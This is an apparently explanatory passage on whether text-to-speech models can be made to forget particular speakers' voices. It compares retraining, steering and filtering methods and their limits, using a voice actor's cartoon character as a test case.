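Retraining with the penalty works well for one person, although the speech that replaces her voice has more wrong words and sounds less natural. With 100 people to forget, the model copies kept speakers only slightly better than forgotten ones. When one clip of each kind is picked at random, the kept speaker's is the closer copy about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The filter with perfect knowledge reaches 91%.

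An earlier abstract of this work, *Targeted speaker poisoning framework in zero shot text to speech*, claimed "strong privacy" for up to 15 speakers. The revised paper is more cautious because the replacement voice may belong to another of the forgotten speakers. With 15 forgotten speakers, the output had an average similarity of 0.91 to whichever of the others it most resembled. The perfect filter and the unprotected model produced the same figure, so it may mainly reflect this encoder's tendency to find a close match for almost anybody in a group of 15. Either way, a developer that protects many performers will find it hard to choose a replacement voice that resembles none of them.

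This study also used only read speech, and tested each speaker on recordings from the same collection as those used for forgetting. It had no listening test, and it reported only averages for the kept speakers. The drop in their average from 0.87 to 0.78 in the last row could reflect a small loss for everyone or a large one for those who resemble somebody on the list.

Work on singing is further behind. *No Encore* (2025), an early study of music generators, found that existing unlearning methods did not work when applied directly to text-to-music models, and that they damaged the rest of the output. The study also calls for a clearer definition of what such a model should forget. Tilley would have to decide whether she wanted it to forget her singing voice, her album or her way of phrasing a folk song.

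### The clip of the cartoon boy

The user has uploaded a recording of the boy's voice, and the developer has recordings only of Tilley's narration. A name filter blocks the request only if the user types a name on its list. A rule that allows only preset voices blocks it because the product accepts no uploads.

An upload filter compares the boy's voice with the narration. At a threshold strict enough to avoid wrongly matching most other people, it would probably find no match, since software recognised actors across characters only about a tenth of the time in the estimate from Yamamoto's results. Checking the output against the same narration does not help, because a good clone of the boy's voice differs from the narration about as much as the real one does.

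TruS fails for the same reason if its pool of opted-out speakers contains only the narration. It does not match the boy's voice to Tilley, so it never starts steering. If the pool also contained the boy's voice, the method might work quite well without further training, because it uses the uploaded clip itself to compute the direction to remove.

The retrained models are harder to predict. They have learned to produce other voices when given Tilley's narration, and whether they do the same with the boy depends on how closely their internal description of him resembles their description of her narrating. The teacher-guided model still copied speakers it was meant to keep, even those moderately similar to a forgotten one, so it will probably copy the boy too if he is no closer to the narration than those speakers were to the forgotten one. StyleTTS2 describes a speaker's voice and manner together,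 which gives little reason to expect better. A generator's internal signals may still connect an actor's characters more reliably than speaker-recognition software does.

None of these studies made a model forget a performer in one voice and then gave it a clip of the same performer in another, and nobody else appears to have tested this. Researchers could test it with recordings of a few dozen actors, each playing several characters. They would train the model to forget each actor's natural voice, give it clips of the characters, and ask listeners who know the roles whether the output still sounds like those characters. They would also need clips of other actors who play similar characters, to see whether a model that refuses to imitate Tilley's boy character also refuses to imitate theirs.

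Tilley could also give the developer recordings of the boy, but the model would then have to forget two voices, or all five if she sent recordings of each. A hundred performers with five voices each would have 500, and StyleTTS2 already had trouble with 100 people reading aloud. The risk that the model would also forget the voices of her colleagues who play boys would increase. If an upload filter wrongly blocks one of them, its operator can make an exception once she proves who she is, and can do the same for Tilley's licensed customers. A retrained model doesn't allow such exceptions, so the developer would have to keep a second copy of the model for everyone with a right to the voice.
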